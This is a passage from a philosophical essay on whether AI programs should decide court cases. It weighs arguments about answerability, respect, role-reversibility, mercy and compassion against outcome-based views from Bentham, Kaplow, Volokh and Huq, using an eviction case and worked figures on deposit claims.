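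The loss Susienka describes occurs even when the ruling is right. Writers on responsibility gaps usually begin with a bad outcome and look for someone to blame, whereas Susienka begins with the judge's duties to the defendant. The judge must endorse the sentence as right for this defendant, knowing what it will mean for her, and make it his own decision. A program can recommend the same sentence, but it cannot take responsibility for applying it to her. An official who only reports the program's result does not take responsibility either. So nobody has performed a duty that the court owed her, even if every expert agrees with the sentence. A patient who learned from an automated letter that her cancer was incurable would have a similar complaint, even though the diagnosis was right.

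Susienka argues that equal respect requires someone to recognise people as equals at a moment when they are vulnerable, and that a court sending everybody to the same unbiased program would only treat them alike. She also thinks people deserve "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". Her example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from patterns in other people's records. This second complaint fits COMPAS and would fit D'Amato's regression, but it fits the tenant's program badly, because the four pages deal with her boiler, her letter and her 400 for heaters. The tenant would have to complain that nobody endorsed the result, which is the stronger part of Susienka's argument.

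The argument covers fewer cases than the argument from answerability. Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions and expects these to mostly concern liberty, health and relationships, with the public deciding exactly where to draw the line. It probably covers a decision that takes away someone's home, but it does not cover a parking fine.

A human judge can also show contempt for the tenant, which is worse than failing to recognise her. The judge might sigh through her evidence or make a remark about people who cannot manage money. A program would not despise her, even if it had learned biased patterns from old rulings. Susienka's argument shows that a decent judge gives the tenant something the program cannot, but it gives her no reason to prefer a contemptuous judge to the program. Susienka comes close to admitting this when she accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment in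 court may want a machine to decide, and says she would not stop them. If they can waive the claim, her argument supports a right to ask for a human judge but gives little support to a ban on automated ones. She adds that turning to machines because judges are prejudiced means giving up on improving the judges. That may be true of a society, but it does little to help a tenant whose hearing is soon.

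Whether machine judgment shows respect may depend partly on the people who choose the system. Suppose a ministry sent tenants' disputes to the program and kept its judges for disputes between companies. Tenants could fairly conclude that the ministry thought less of them, even though the program itself had no opinion of them. If ministers had to use the same program for their own divorces, part of what makes machine judgment look degrading would be gone. Susienka would say that something was still missing, because nobody would have considered what each divorce meant for the couple.

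Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and she names Tasioulas and the legal scholar Aziz Huq as advocates of it. The reference to Huq is misleading, since his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision* criticises the case for such a right.

### The person who hands the decision over

Susienka thinks that outsourcing a grave decision also diminishes the person who outsources it. She takes the idea of "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracy breaks down when people feel that their contribution makes no difference. Someone who applies a law to a particular person has to confront what the law does. A judge who evicts forty tenants in a morning may begin to wonder whether two months' arrears is the right threshold, and may say so in a judgment that a minister reads. Susienka fears that people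 who leave such decisions to machines will stop asking these questions and gradually lose the ability to ask them well.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein similarly write in their book on noise, in a passage Tasioulas quotes, that officials who lose their discretion may feel "like cogs in a machine". They treat this feeling too as an obstacle to reform. On Susienka's account, however, the feeling can be accurate, because the officials have given up part of what made them responsible agents.

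Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity judges have as human beings, which they cannot lose, from the dignity of their office, which depends on their role and social position and can shrink. It sounds extravagant to say that a judge loses human dignity by using a program, but the claim is more modest if it refers to the dignity of office. A judge who reads out results all day has plausibly lost some of that.

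This half of Susienka's argument is the weaker one. Courts exist for the people who come before them, and keeping a judge's moral abilities in practice is no consolation to a tenant who loses her home through his mistake. Most of the harm also builds up over years of widespread outsourcing, though Susienka thinks a single outsourced ruling is a problem too. A defender of the outcome view can count lost skills and a failure to notice bad laws among the harms of automation. Tasioulas himself lists the loss of human skill among the objections that concern results.

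### Judges who could be judged

The argument from equality rests more on the relation between judge and judged than on what goes on in the judge's mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend an ideal they call role-reversibility, which holds that whoever judges should also be liable to judgment, so that the two parties could in principle change places. They argue that this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. They see this as a reason to keep some decisions in human hands even if machines become better at them in every measurable way.

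Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors live under the law they apply, and any of them could later be a defendant. They think this explains some of the jury's main features and is one of the best reasons for keeping it, though they do not claim it is why juries came into being. The idea also helps with a problem that juries raise for the argument from answerability. A jury that gives no reasons offers the defendant little explanation, but its verdict does come from people who could be judged in the same way.

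Professional judges fit the ideal less well. The tenant's judge could rent a flat and fall three months behind, but on a judge's salary he probably won't. In some other courts, the judge cannot change places with the person being judged. An immigration judge who orders a deportation is usually a citizen and so cannot be deported under the same law, and a judge in a youth court cannot become a minor again. Many existing courts therefore fail the test if role-reversibility requires a realistic chance of changing places. More courts would pass if a bare legal possibility were enough, but it is hard to see what the tenant would gain from that.

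The ideal is easiest to defend as a claim about courts in general. The judge may never face eviction, but he could be on the losing side of a divorce or a boundary dispute, or face prosecution for dangerous driving. He knows that other judges have power over him, as he has power over the person before him. The program is not subject to courts in this way, because it has no marriage, land or driving licence to lose.

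In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and that a court with machine judges might achieve those ends in another way. For instance, one purpose of making judges live under the law may be to prevent a privileged group from imposing burdens that it will never bear. A program belongs to no such group and gains nothing by being harsh. On this view, role-reversibility could be necessary only as long as humans do the judging.

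The reply works if equality between judge and judged is valuable for what it prevents. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it has value apart from its effects, as part of what it means for citizens to govern themselves. But citizens could also govern themselves by electing a parliament that adopts the program, and voting that parliament out if they dislike the results. To answer this objection, they would have to hold that self-government requires citizens to decide individual cases as well as make the rules for them. That idea is attractive in serious criminal trials, where a jury decides, but it seems less compelling in a possession court, where a salaried official decides alone.

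### Mercy

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later gave another reason for wanting judges who are vulnerable to judgment. They argue that such judges are more likely to show mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. They place the idea in a tradition running from the early Greek philosopher Anaximander through Aristotle to the Roman Stoic Seneca.

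A later version of the claim is milder. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a short account of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave in February 2026, says that justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it. The merciful side of judgment will therefore, it says, be "far harder to automate" than the just side. This is easier to defend than "impossible", although the wording may be the school's rather than Brennan-Marquez's.

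A program could produce lenient sentences, so anyone who argues that it could not be merciful has to explain what mercy involves besides leniency. One answer is that a merciful judge could have imposed the full penalty but chose not to, out of concern for the offender. That would rule out any machine that lacks such concern, but it leaves open whether an offender who receives the same reduction from a machine is worse off.

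Tasioulas points out that the law can make room for mercy, for example through sentencing guidelines that treat repentance as a ground for leniency. A program could apply at least some of these guidelines. If mercy instead goes beyond any reason a judge could state, two equally repentant offenders may receive different sentences, and the harsher one will look arbitrary to the person serving it. Kant called mercy toward offenders the highest injustice, with a few narrow exceptions.

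Judges also have less room for mercy in civil cases. The court cannot forgive the tenant's debt out of kindness, because the money belongs to the landlord, and the statute requires the court to evict her. She could ask for mercy only on smaller matters, such as a few more weeks to find somewhere to live.

### Following the same law

Tasioulas has his own argument from equality, which he calls reciprocity. He means that officials and citizens recognise each other as rational agents and act as such, because the same law guides them both. The term does not refer here to an exchange that benefits both sides. The tenant used her understanding of the housing statute to decide how much rent she could safely hold back, and the judge used his to decide whether she had held back too much. Each could treat the other as someone able to follow a rule and answerable to it. Tasioulas builds here on Fuller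 and another legal philosopher, John Finnis.

A trial shows the relationship between judge and judged. The parties argue that they followed the law, and by giving reasons the judge can show that he weighed their arguments when deciding what the law required. Juries extend the relationship to citizens with no legal training. Tasioulas thinks the same idea leads to democracy, in which citizens make the laws together.

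This version of equality avoids the problem of wealthy judges, because the judge need not be at risk of eviction. The law only has to guide his decision, as it guided the tenant's actions. Tasioulas describes two levels of this equality. At the wider level, human beings use their reason to act as they should, whether as officials or as citizens. At the narrower level, members of one political community do so under their own law. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, which still hears final appeals from several Caribbean countries, shows that the wider level can exist without the narrower one. Its judges reason about Caribbean law as carefully as a local court would, but most of them don't belong to the communities governed by that law. Many lawyers in the region object to the arrangement partly for that reason, but few of them would say that a foreign judge is no better than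 a machine.

The value of reciprocity is harder to specify than that of a fair hearing. A reliable program would protect the tenant's ability to plan, so reciprocity must have some other value. A person who plays chess against a computer follows the same rules as her opponent and can enjoy the game, even if she misses playing against a human. Tasioulas has to say that what she misses matters more in court. He can point out that chess players agree to play and do not lose their homes when they lose a game. Perhaps a state that uses force against people should do so through someone bound by reasons in the same way as they are. But this argument appeals to the same intuition as his case for answerability.

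### Conscience, compassion and lived experience

In August 2026 the Chief Justice of India, Surya Kant, told a visiting German judge that artificial intelligence might assist judicial reasoning but "cannot substitute judicial conscience". The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026) reports the remark but no argument for it. Draft regulations from a committee of his court give a better idea of what he may have meant. They would allow AI to do scheduling, transcription and translation, but not to assess whether a witness is credible, whether an accused person might flee or reoffend, or whether to grant bail. The need for conscience does not obviously explain why the draft draws the line there. Whether someone will flee is a prediction, and a program may well make it better than a judge. Conscience matters more in deciding whether a one-in-five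 risk of flight justifies locking up a person whom no court has convicted.

The Chief Justice of Western Australia, Peter Quinlan, gave a fuller account of a similar worry that month. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that he is troubled by the prospect that AI might succeed, producing rulings that are fairer, more predictable and just as learned as those of human judges. He fears that the law would then lose its connection with qualia, the felt quality of conscious experience, and with people's understanding of one another as conscious beings. He thinks these created and sustained the law, and that without them it might become unrecognisable.

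Quinlan worries more about the law's long-term development than about any single ruling. The housing statute's exception for bad landlords presumably exists because its drafters knew what a cold flat is like. A program that applies the exception correctly gives the tenant the benefit of their experience, though it has none of its own. Trouble is more likely after programs have spent several decades interpreting the statute based on earlier programs' rulings. By then the meaning of "default" might have drifted so far that a cold tenant would not recognise it. Lawmakers could correct the drift if they noticed it. Quinlan gives a reason to keep people with ordinary lives involved in developing the law, though they would not have to decide every case.

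Compassion is more directly relevant to the tenant. In *Poetic Justice* (1995), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that good judges need imagination and sympathy as well as legal knowledge and detachment. Reading novels helps develop these abilities because, as Kolednjak explains in *Poetic justice*, readers come to identify with characters whose circumstances differ from their own. Nussbaum modelled the judge's emotions on those of a concerned spectator with no personal stake in the outcome, and did not want judges to give way to whatever they felt. Such a judge could understand the tenant's dread of losing her home without wanting her to win.

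The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha develops this into an ideal for courts that use AI. In her ideal, judges have virtues that lead them to acknowledge the parties' individuality and dignity, to use their emotions to understand a case more fully, and to use their imagination. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), older kinds of AI seem to work against this ideal, but judges who use generative AI responsibly might come closer to it. For example, a judge could ask a program to describe November from the tenant's side and then from the landlord's. Smuha also warns that relying on such tools can undermine the same virtues, and she thinks the overall effect depends on how courts design and use them.

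The argument from compassion can be read in two ways. On the first, sympathy helps a judge find things out. A judge who can imagine the flat will realise that a tenant with a small child could not wait a fortnight for a repair, so the heaters were a reasonable expense. Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes seem to have something like this in mind. As *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* summarises them, they oppose AI judges because judges without empathy would respond less well to the emotions underlying a case. If sympathy matters only because it helps a judge notice things, a program that noticed the same things without feeling anything would do as well, and a judge who sympathised mainly with people like himself would do worse. On the second reading, the judge owes the tenant compassion whether or not it teaches him anything. This is a claim about respect, and it is close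 to Susienka's.

A third possibility is that experience gives a judge standing to speak. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Susienka cites in support of her view, writes that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not" and that an ethical claim gets part of its force from the life of the person making it. This is plausible for advice, since a friend who has been broke has more right to lecture the tenant about budgeting than one who has always been rich. But judges get their authority from their office. A ruling binds the tenant equally whether the judge grew up poor or rich, and many people would consider this one of the better features of courts.

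### Having the capacity and using it

A judge hearing his thirty-eighth claim of the morning might read the tenant's file carefully and apply the statute correctly, yet feel nothing. He is capable of grasping what the order will do to her but has not done so. The arguments differ on whether she has still received what the program could not give her.

On Susienka's account, it seems she has not. Bearing the weight of a decision is something a judge has to do, and Susienka says that a life-changing decision "ought not leave us cold". A legal right to a human decision would then be too weak to secure what Susienka cares about, since the tenant could exercise it and get this judge. Courts would also have to give judges fewer cases and more time, and perhaps require them to deliver grave rulings in person. Still, insisting on feeling might be too demanding. A surgeon who stays calm during an operation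 can take the patient's life as seriously as one whose hands shake, and the same may be true of a judge who has learned to keep his distance. Susienka needs the judge to attend to what the order means for the tenant and to accept it as his decision, and the judge who is thinking about lunch has not done the first.

Tasioulas's view offers the tenant more, because he values even the possibility that a judge will do better. She can also complain that an inattentive judge wronged her, since he could and should have paid attention, but she cannot say this of a program that is unable to pay attention. Few people want a judge in order to have someone who can let them down. The judge's capacity to do better is valuable because of what can follow from her complaint, such as an apology or a better hearing for the next tenant, and if it goes unused and nothing ever follows, it is worth very little.

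The judge's state of mind hardly matters for role-reversibility. A judge who is thinking about lunch satisfies the ideal because he is as liable to judgment as his most conscientious colleague. He shows little of the "there but for the grace of god" attitude that is supposed to come with it. But his inattention is easier to criticise because he would not accept it from a judge in his own case.

### Whether the decider must be human

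Most of these arguments, taken strictly, require a judge to have some property that humans have and present machines lack. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make this explicit by saying that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Merely naming a program as a defendant would not be enough, because it would be vulnerable to a conviction only if it had interests that a sentence could damage. Most people would also want to know whether it could suffer. So role-reversibility seems to require a judge that is sentient, or at least has something at stake, and is subject to the same courts.

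Susienka's requirements are stricter. She accepts that some AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can reflect on themselves or take up moral responsibility. She also asks whether, even if they could, people should pass their duties to an agent that lacks the obligations we have to one another. In her view, a judge owes the defendant recognition partly as one member of a society to another. That condition excludes a wise visitor from another planet as well as a program, at least until the visitor settles here. Susienka does not discuss whether foreign judges would meet it.

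| Argument | What the decider needs | Must the decider be human? |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing the moral weight (Susienka) | A grasp of what is at stake for this person, and responsibility for the decision | In practice yes; in principle a self-aware, responsible being with the right ties to the person judged |
| Role-reversibility (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson) | Liability to the same kind of judgment | No, but it must have something to lose |
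| Reciprocity (Tasioulas) | The ability to weigh reasons and be guided by law | No, though he describes the relationship as one between human beings |
| Compassion as a way of understanding | Awareness of what sympathy would reveal | No, and it may not need feelings |
| Lived experience | A conscious life, and perhaps one like ours | Only if the experience has to be human experience |

The appeal to lived experience comes closest to requiring that a judge be human. A sentient machine might know pain or fear and still have no idea what it is like to be cold in a rented flat with a child to look after. But a judge who has never rented or had children may not know either, and nobody thinks this disqualifies him. He can ask, listen and imagine. Tasioulas suggests that a shared human nature helps people to interpret one another, which is a good reason to expect a human judge to understand the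 tenant more easily than a non-human one would. Being human is therefore an advantage for a judge, though a being of another kind might partly gain the same advantage through training or wide reading.

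## The argument that only results matter

The arguments for a responsible judge compare a judge deciding the tenant's case with a program deciding it. But in a crowded court, the alternative to the program may be that she waits years for a decision. Supporters of the outcome view have worried about such delays for two centuries. They think courts exist to give effect to the law, and that a society should choose between judges, juries and programs by how well each does this and at what cost.

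### Bentham on the purpose of procedure

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, set out an early version of the view in *Scotch Reform*, a book of letters about an 1806 government plan to change the Scottish civil courts. *‘Corruptions In the Administration of Justice’* (Draper, 2004) explains that Bentham gave procedure two ends. The direct end is to reach decisions that conform to the substantive law, which is the law, such as the housing statute, that sets out people's rights and duties. The collateral end is to prevent delay, vexation and expense. The two can conflict, because any procedure takes some time and causes some trouble. Bentham therefore objected to these burdens only when they were "superfluous or preponderant", meaning that they served no purpose or outweighed the good they did.

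Bentham also distinguished a "misdecision", in which a court decides wrongly, from a "failure of justice", in which it never reaches a decision on the evidence, typically because it dismisses the case on a technicality. Much the same thing happens when a claim waits in a queue until the claimant gives up. Someone who assesses only the quality of a court's judgments will miss these failures, because there is no judgment to assess.

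Bentham blamed the courts' failures on self-interest. Judges and lawyers, whom he called "Judge and Co.", earned a fee for each step in a case and so had a motive to add steps. He described the civil courts as shops with "delay sold by the year as broadcloth is sold by the piece". He wanted to pay judges salaries, abolish most rules of procedure and let the judge hear almost any relevant evidence. His model was a father settling a family quarrel. This is a personal way of deciding, but Bentham valued it because it was quick and left nothing out. He kept oral testimony and cross-examination because he thought they worked.

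Bentham would get good judging by making the judge's interest coincide with his duty. Having to answer for a ruling can help with this, as a salary does, but in his view it has no further value. A program earns no fees, but the company that supplies it might. If the ministry paid per claim, the company would profit from more claims, and Bentham would presumably want to change the contract.

### What accuracy is worth

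Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, thinks accurate rulings are valuable only for their effects on people's welfare, mainly because they deter harmful acts without discouraging harmless ones. In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (2015), he rejects the view that courts should aim for as many correct rulings, or as few wrong ones, as possible. He points out that a society could eliminate judicial errors by abolishing the courts, or ruin itself by spending its entire national income on finding the truth about a single accident.

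Suppose a careless driver is likely to cause injuries costing 50,000 on average. He cannot know whether he will hit a retired teacher who loses 20,000 or a surgeon who loses 80,000. One court awards every victim 50,000, while another spends 5,000 per case on experts and awards the exact loss. Before the accident, the driver expects to pay 50,000 in either court, so the experts make him no more careful. Kaplow concludes that the extra accuracy is a waste as far as the driver's behaviour goes. It may still benefit victims, who would rather not risk getting too little.

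Accuracy does affect behaviour when people can foresee what a court will find. A landlord who gets a letter about a broken boiler knows he got it. If he expects the court to find this out, he has a reason to send an engineer. So it may be worth paying for an accurate finding about the letter, even if an exact figure for the cost of running the heaters is not worth the trouble.

Kaplow treats the experience of taking part in a case in the same way. He counts stress and lost time against a court and a feeling of vindication in its favor. He suspects that most litigants find the experience unpleasant, because most cases settle and most people with much at stake appear through lawyers. He adds that if people greatly valued elaborate hearings, insurers and credit card companies would compete to offer them. This evidence has little bearing on the tenant's question. People settle to save money and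 avoid risk, and few imagine suing the bank when they choose a credit card. Someone who hates going to court can still want a person to answer for the result.

### Procedures as tools

The American philosopher Richard Arneson defends a similar view of political procedures, known as instrumentalism. He holds that democracy is justified when it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative, and that nobody has a right to a vote for its own sake. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and Arneson thinks a claim to such power depends on the consequences of granting it.

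A judge has far more power over the tenant than any voter does, so on this reasoning he has no right to keep it if a program would use it better. Many people reject instrumentalism about democracy because they think equal votes express the equality of citizens. They could still accept instrumentalism about courts, where a few officials hold the power and are usually chosen for their competence. But Arneson's point about power counts only against the judge's claim to power. The tenant wants the state to use its power over her in a certain way, which does not give her power over anyone, so it takes a further argument to show that she has no claim to this.

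Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Fairness Versus Welfare* that lawmakers should assess legal rules, including rules of procedure, only by their effects on people's welfare, and should give fairness no weight of its own. They make an exception for the distribution of income. They argue that if lawmakers do give weight to a notion of fairness, everyone will end up worse off in some situations.

The two construction firms that agree to let an AI system settle their disputes expect to save time and money. If the courts refuse to enforce the system's rulings because no human wrote them, both firms lose those savings for the sake of something neither wanted. This is a good argument against Meliniotis's condition, which the parties cannot waive by promising in advance to accept whatever the system decides. It is weaker against a right to ask for a human judge, because firms that preferred the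 machine would not use the right.

Kaplow and Shavell also try to explain why ideas of fairness appeal to people. They suggest that those who believe in these ideas tend to treat others better, that following them may lead indirectly to good results, and that some people simply have a taste for them. On this account, the tenant's wish for an answerable judge is a taste, like a wish for a courthouse closer to home. She would probably reject this description. If she came to prefer coffee to tea, nobody would wrong her by no longer serving tea. But if the court owes her a person who will answer for the eviction, it still owes her this even if people lose interest in the matter.

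### Volokh's test

Comparing courts by their results requires a way to tell good rulings from bad. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a competition named after John Henry, the railway worker in an American folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten ordinary judges write opinions in the same cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It does not have to beat the best judge, because most litigants' cases are not heard by the best judge.

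Volokh wants a different test for findings of fact. The contestants would watch recorded testimony in cases where the organisers already know what happened, for instance because conclusive evidence emerged later. The program would have to get the facts right at least as often as the judges.

He would start by having programs draft opinions for judges to check. If the judges almost never had to change anything, he would promote the program to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops reviewing each of her briefs. The analogy supports his claim about reliability, but a new partner also takes on responsibility for her work. Once the program replaces the judge who approved its drafts, that judge is no longer responsible for the decisions, and neither is anyone else.

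Volokh sees no loss in this, because he regards a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility as means to fair and sound rulings. His comparison of how we check judges and programs helps to explain why people might mistake the oath and sense of responsibility for more than means. Showing a judge a case again with only the defendant's race changed would reveal little about his biases, because he would remember the first version. So people have to rely largely on his character. With a program, testers can erase the first version from its memory before giving it the second. Volokh similarly thinks we need compassionate judgments, whether or not they come from a compassionate judge.

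Volokh has doubts too, mostly about security. A single program might decide every case in a jurisdiction, so an attacker would gain much more by tampering with it than by bribing one judge. He also accepts that even irrational public hostility might be reason enough to reject machine judges. He would let a council of humans decide the most divisive constitutional questions, which he thinks call for moral or political judgment more than legal reasoning.

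### Unequal treatment by conscientious judges

Richard Susskind, a British writer on technology and the law, calls this general approach "outcome-thinking". As Tasioulas reports, he also describes an "AI fallacy", the mistake of assuming that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it. Pointing out this fallacy is a fair reply to someone who says that a program cannot get evictions right because it does not reason like a lawyer, but it does not answer someone who accepts that the program gets them right and still wants a person to be responsible.

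The research on noise is a harder problem for defenders of human judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise. A judge may decide differently on different days, for reasons unrelated to the cases. Some judges are harsher than others on average. And two judges who are equally harsh on average may be harsh towards different people. For example, one may be strict with tenants who miss hearings and the other with tenants who keep dogs.

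Their best-known example comes from American asylum cases assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another admitted 88 per cent. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the second judge had far more deserving applicants. It also lets us estimate the minimum number of mistakes without knowing who deserved asylum. Suppose each judge hears 100 applicants, 40 of whom have good claims. The first judge must have wrongly refused at least 35 people, and the second must have wrongly admitted at least 48. Together they made at least 83 mistakes in 200 decisions. This minimum is the same if the number of good claims in each group is anywhere from 5 to 88, and higher if it is outside that range.

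Both judges may have listened carefully, given reasons and stood behind every ruling. An applicant before the first judge still had almost no chance of success, even though someone answered for the decision. Each refusal might look sensible on its own, so someone had to compare the results of many cases to find the problem, because reading the judge's reasons would not have revealed it.

However, removing noise does not by itself make decisions correct. A program that refused every asylum applicant would be consistent. Noise is a reason to doubt the judges, but anyone who wants to replace them with a program still has to show that it is right more often.

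### A right to a better decision

People in the European Union have a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a general justification for such a right and concludes that there is none. Accuracy does not justify it, because machines often make fewer mistakes than people in tasks that both can do. He cites Flint, Michigan, where a program was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. When the city returned to human decisions in 2018 under pressure from residents, its crews found defective pipes far less often.

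Huq also questions the assumption that a human decider shows people more respect. A welfare claimant or a defendant in a busy court may have a powerful stranger, perhaps one who dislikes them, discuss their failings in public and sum them up in a few minutes. Huq thinks an impersonal decision could sometimes be better for their dignity. He adds that a defendant without legal training may find the criminal courts as baffling as an algorithm. These are good replies to the claim that human judges always treat people well, but Tasioulas and Susienka do not rely on it.

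One of Huq's own examples shows why people might want the right anyway. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq would respond to such errors by improving the system. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require, among other things, that the system not rely on flawed data. That might spare the next applicant, but Taylor needed somebody to notice that the decision about her was wrong. A supporter of the outcome view can accept this and endorse paying officials to check doubtful cases, provided the checks catch enough errors.

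Huq criticized the right, but he still thought machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and that much of what courts do has one. That would include deciding what "caused" means in the tenant's case. He had in mind systems that learn from past data to predict something measurable, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Programs that can write a legal argument are not limited to such predictions, so his technical objection is weaker now than it was in 2020. But it is still hard to say how anyone would measure whether such a program had interpreted "caused" correctly.

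Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that the European right has failed, whether its purpose is to ensure accurate decisions or to protect dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways, which suggests that someone can reject the right without adopting the outcome view.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes Huq's argument in a different direction in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and may one day demand a right to have a machine decide. He points to eBay, where customers who use the automated system for settling disputes are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. But people choose to shop on eBay and usually have little money at stake there, so their satisfaction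 is weak evidence about evictions. People can also disagree about what makes a decision better. Tasioulas could accept the right Coglianese proposes and say that, other things being equal, a decision is better if someone answers for it.

### Ten thousand claims

An example with invented figures shows what a court might give up by insisting that a human be responsible for each decision. Suppose tenants bring 10,000 claims a year against landlords who have kept their deposits. The judges have time for 6,000 and decide 90 per cent of them correctly. They make 5,400 correct rulings and 600 wrong ones, and leave 4,000 claims undecided. A program could decide all 10,000 and get 92 per cent right, making 9,200 correct rulings and 800 wrong ones.

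The program makes more mistakes than the judges, but it leaves nobody waiting. Which of them gets better results depends on how bad it is to leave a claim undecided.

| An undecided claim counts as | Errors under the judges | Accuracy at which the program breaks even | Better option if the program is 92% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full error | 4,600 | 54% | Program |
| Half an error | 2,600 | 74% | Program |
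| No error | 600 | 94% | Judges |

The middle row is a reasonable guess if the undecided claims never get a ruling and half of them are good. Without a ruling, the landlord keeps the deposit. For a tenant with a good claim, this is as bad as wrongly losing, while a tenant with a bad claim gets the same result as from a correct ruling. If the claimants only have to wait longer, an undecided claim should count for less. But the program still comes out ahead as long as an undecided claim counts for more than a twentieth of an error, because 4,000 claims at a twentieth of an error each equal the 200 extra mistakes.

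The last row is also less favourable to the judges than it looks. If the program is equally accurate in all the claims, it makes 480 mistakes in the 6,000 that the judges would have heard, compared with their 600. Its other 320 mistakes are in claims that the judges would never have reached. Counting an undecided claim as no error penalises the program for deciding those claims, and would give the best score to a court that decided none.

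In this example, insisting on a judge means 3,800 fewer correct rulings and 200 fewer wrong ones a year. Tenants who get a hearing benefit from having a judge who answers for the ruling. Most of the harm falls on tenants with good claims who get no ruling, while landlords who wrongly kept a deposit gain from the delay. Tenants who never go to court may also lose out, because a landlord who knows that four claims in ten go nowhere has less reason to return a deposit. Because people respond to the chance of a ruling, the number of claims would not stay at 10,000 once the program arrived. Quick rulings might encourage more tenants to sue or persuade more landlords to return deposits.

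There are other options besides these two courts. The government could appoint two-thirds more judges to hear every claim, at taxpayers' expense. Or the judges could keep their 6,000 claims and leave the other 4,000 to the program. That would produce 9,080 correct rulings, 120 fewer than the program would manage alone. Compared with full automation, 6,000 people would have a judge, and there would be one fewer correct ruling for every fifty of them. No one would be answerable for the other 4,000 rulings, but without the program those people would have had no ruling at all. They might still resent it if the court always sent the poorest tenants to the program, so the court could let people choose between a quick ruling from the program and waiting for a judge.

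In these figures, 800 mistakes by one program also count the same as 800 mistakes by many judges. A program that applied the deposit rules wrongly might make the same mistake against every tenant with a cat. This would be worse than scattered errors if it went unnoticed, but easier to fix once found, since one correction would cover all future cases.

### Strict and moderate versions

The emphasis on results has a strict and a moderate version. On the strict version, the process has no value apart from its effects. Kaplow and Shavell hold this view about law in general, and Volokh's argument about oaths and responsibility comes close to it. On the moderate version, having a responsible decider is valuable in itself, but better results can outweigh that value.

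On both versions, the program is better than a court that leaves 4,000 people waiting. They differ when the judges keep their 6,000 claims and the program takes the rest. Someone who holds the strict view would still replace the judges to gain 120 correct rulings, unless the change had some other bad effect. Someone who holds the moderate view might give up those rulings so that 6,000 people have a judge who answers to them. The two also disagree about the original eviction, in which the ruling is the same either way. Only someone who holds the moderate view would say that the tenant loses something if the program decides, and that no better result makes up for it.

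The moderate version is much easier to defend, because it lets people keep the intuition Tasioulas relies on. It is also compatible with most of what he says, since he leaves open how much answerability matters. The two sides would then have to argue about how many correct rulings a responsible judge is worth, for example in a deposit claim or a murder trial. Meliniotis, who treats human authorship as a strict requirement, would reject both versions.

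### Coin tosses and correct answers

One objection to the strict version is that, if only results count, a tenant seems to have no complaint against a judge who evicts her on the toss of a coin and happens to be right. The usual reply is that we should judge a way of deciding by the results it tends to produce, and a coin is wrong about half the time. The tenant can then complain that the judge exposed her to a serious risk of losing her home unlawfully, much as a pedestrian can complain about a drunk driver who narrowly missed her.

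The objection is harder to answer if the coin always lands on the correct side. A supporter of the strict view can still ask for written reasons, so that other tenants know what the law requires when a statute is unclear. But if a sound explanation came with every flip, he would have to accept the coin as a judge. Some readers will find this absurd, and others will think it seems absurd only because no real coin behaves this way. A program with an excellent record is a more realistic version of the same case, so the coin example mainly restates the disagreement.

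A harder question is who decides what counts as correct. In the worked example, somebody had to know that 92 per cent of the program's rulings were right. This might be possible when the dispute is about whether a landlord received a letter, but it is much harder when competent lawyers disagree about the law. Volokh avoids the problem by asking whether an opinion persuades the panel, because people have different ideas of what is correct and one person may find several answers defensible.

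Persuasion is an imperfect substitute, since a skilful writer can make a weak argument look strong. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting such arguments. His test would be more reliable if the panel also read the best opinion for the other side. A reader who sees only an argument that "caused" means "made the difference" may agree with it, but might have agreed just as readily with an argument that it means "contributed to".

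The result also depends on who sits on the panel. Suppose six of its ten members think the landlord caused the tenant's arrears only if they would not have arisen without his default, and four think it is enough that his default contributed. The program adopts the first reading and passes the test. With a different panel, a program that adopts the second reading might have passed, and the tenant would have kept her home. Volokh accepts that different panels may choose different programs and that choosing the panel may be a political matter, as choosing judges for the United States Supreme Court already is. So even if only results matter, people must decide which results a court should aim for. Those people can explain why they trusted this panel and its reading of the statute, and voters can remove them if the explanation is poor.

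## Can reasons be given by something that does not hold them?

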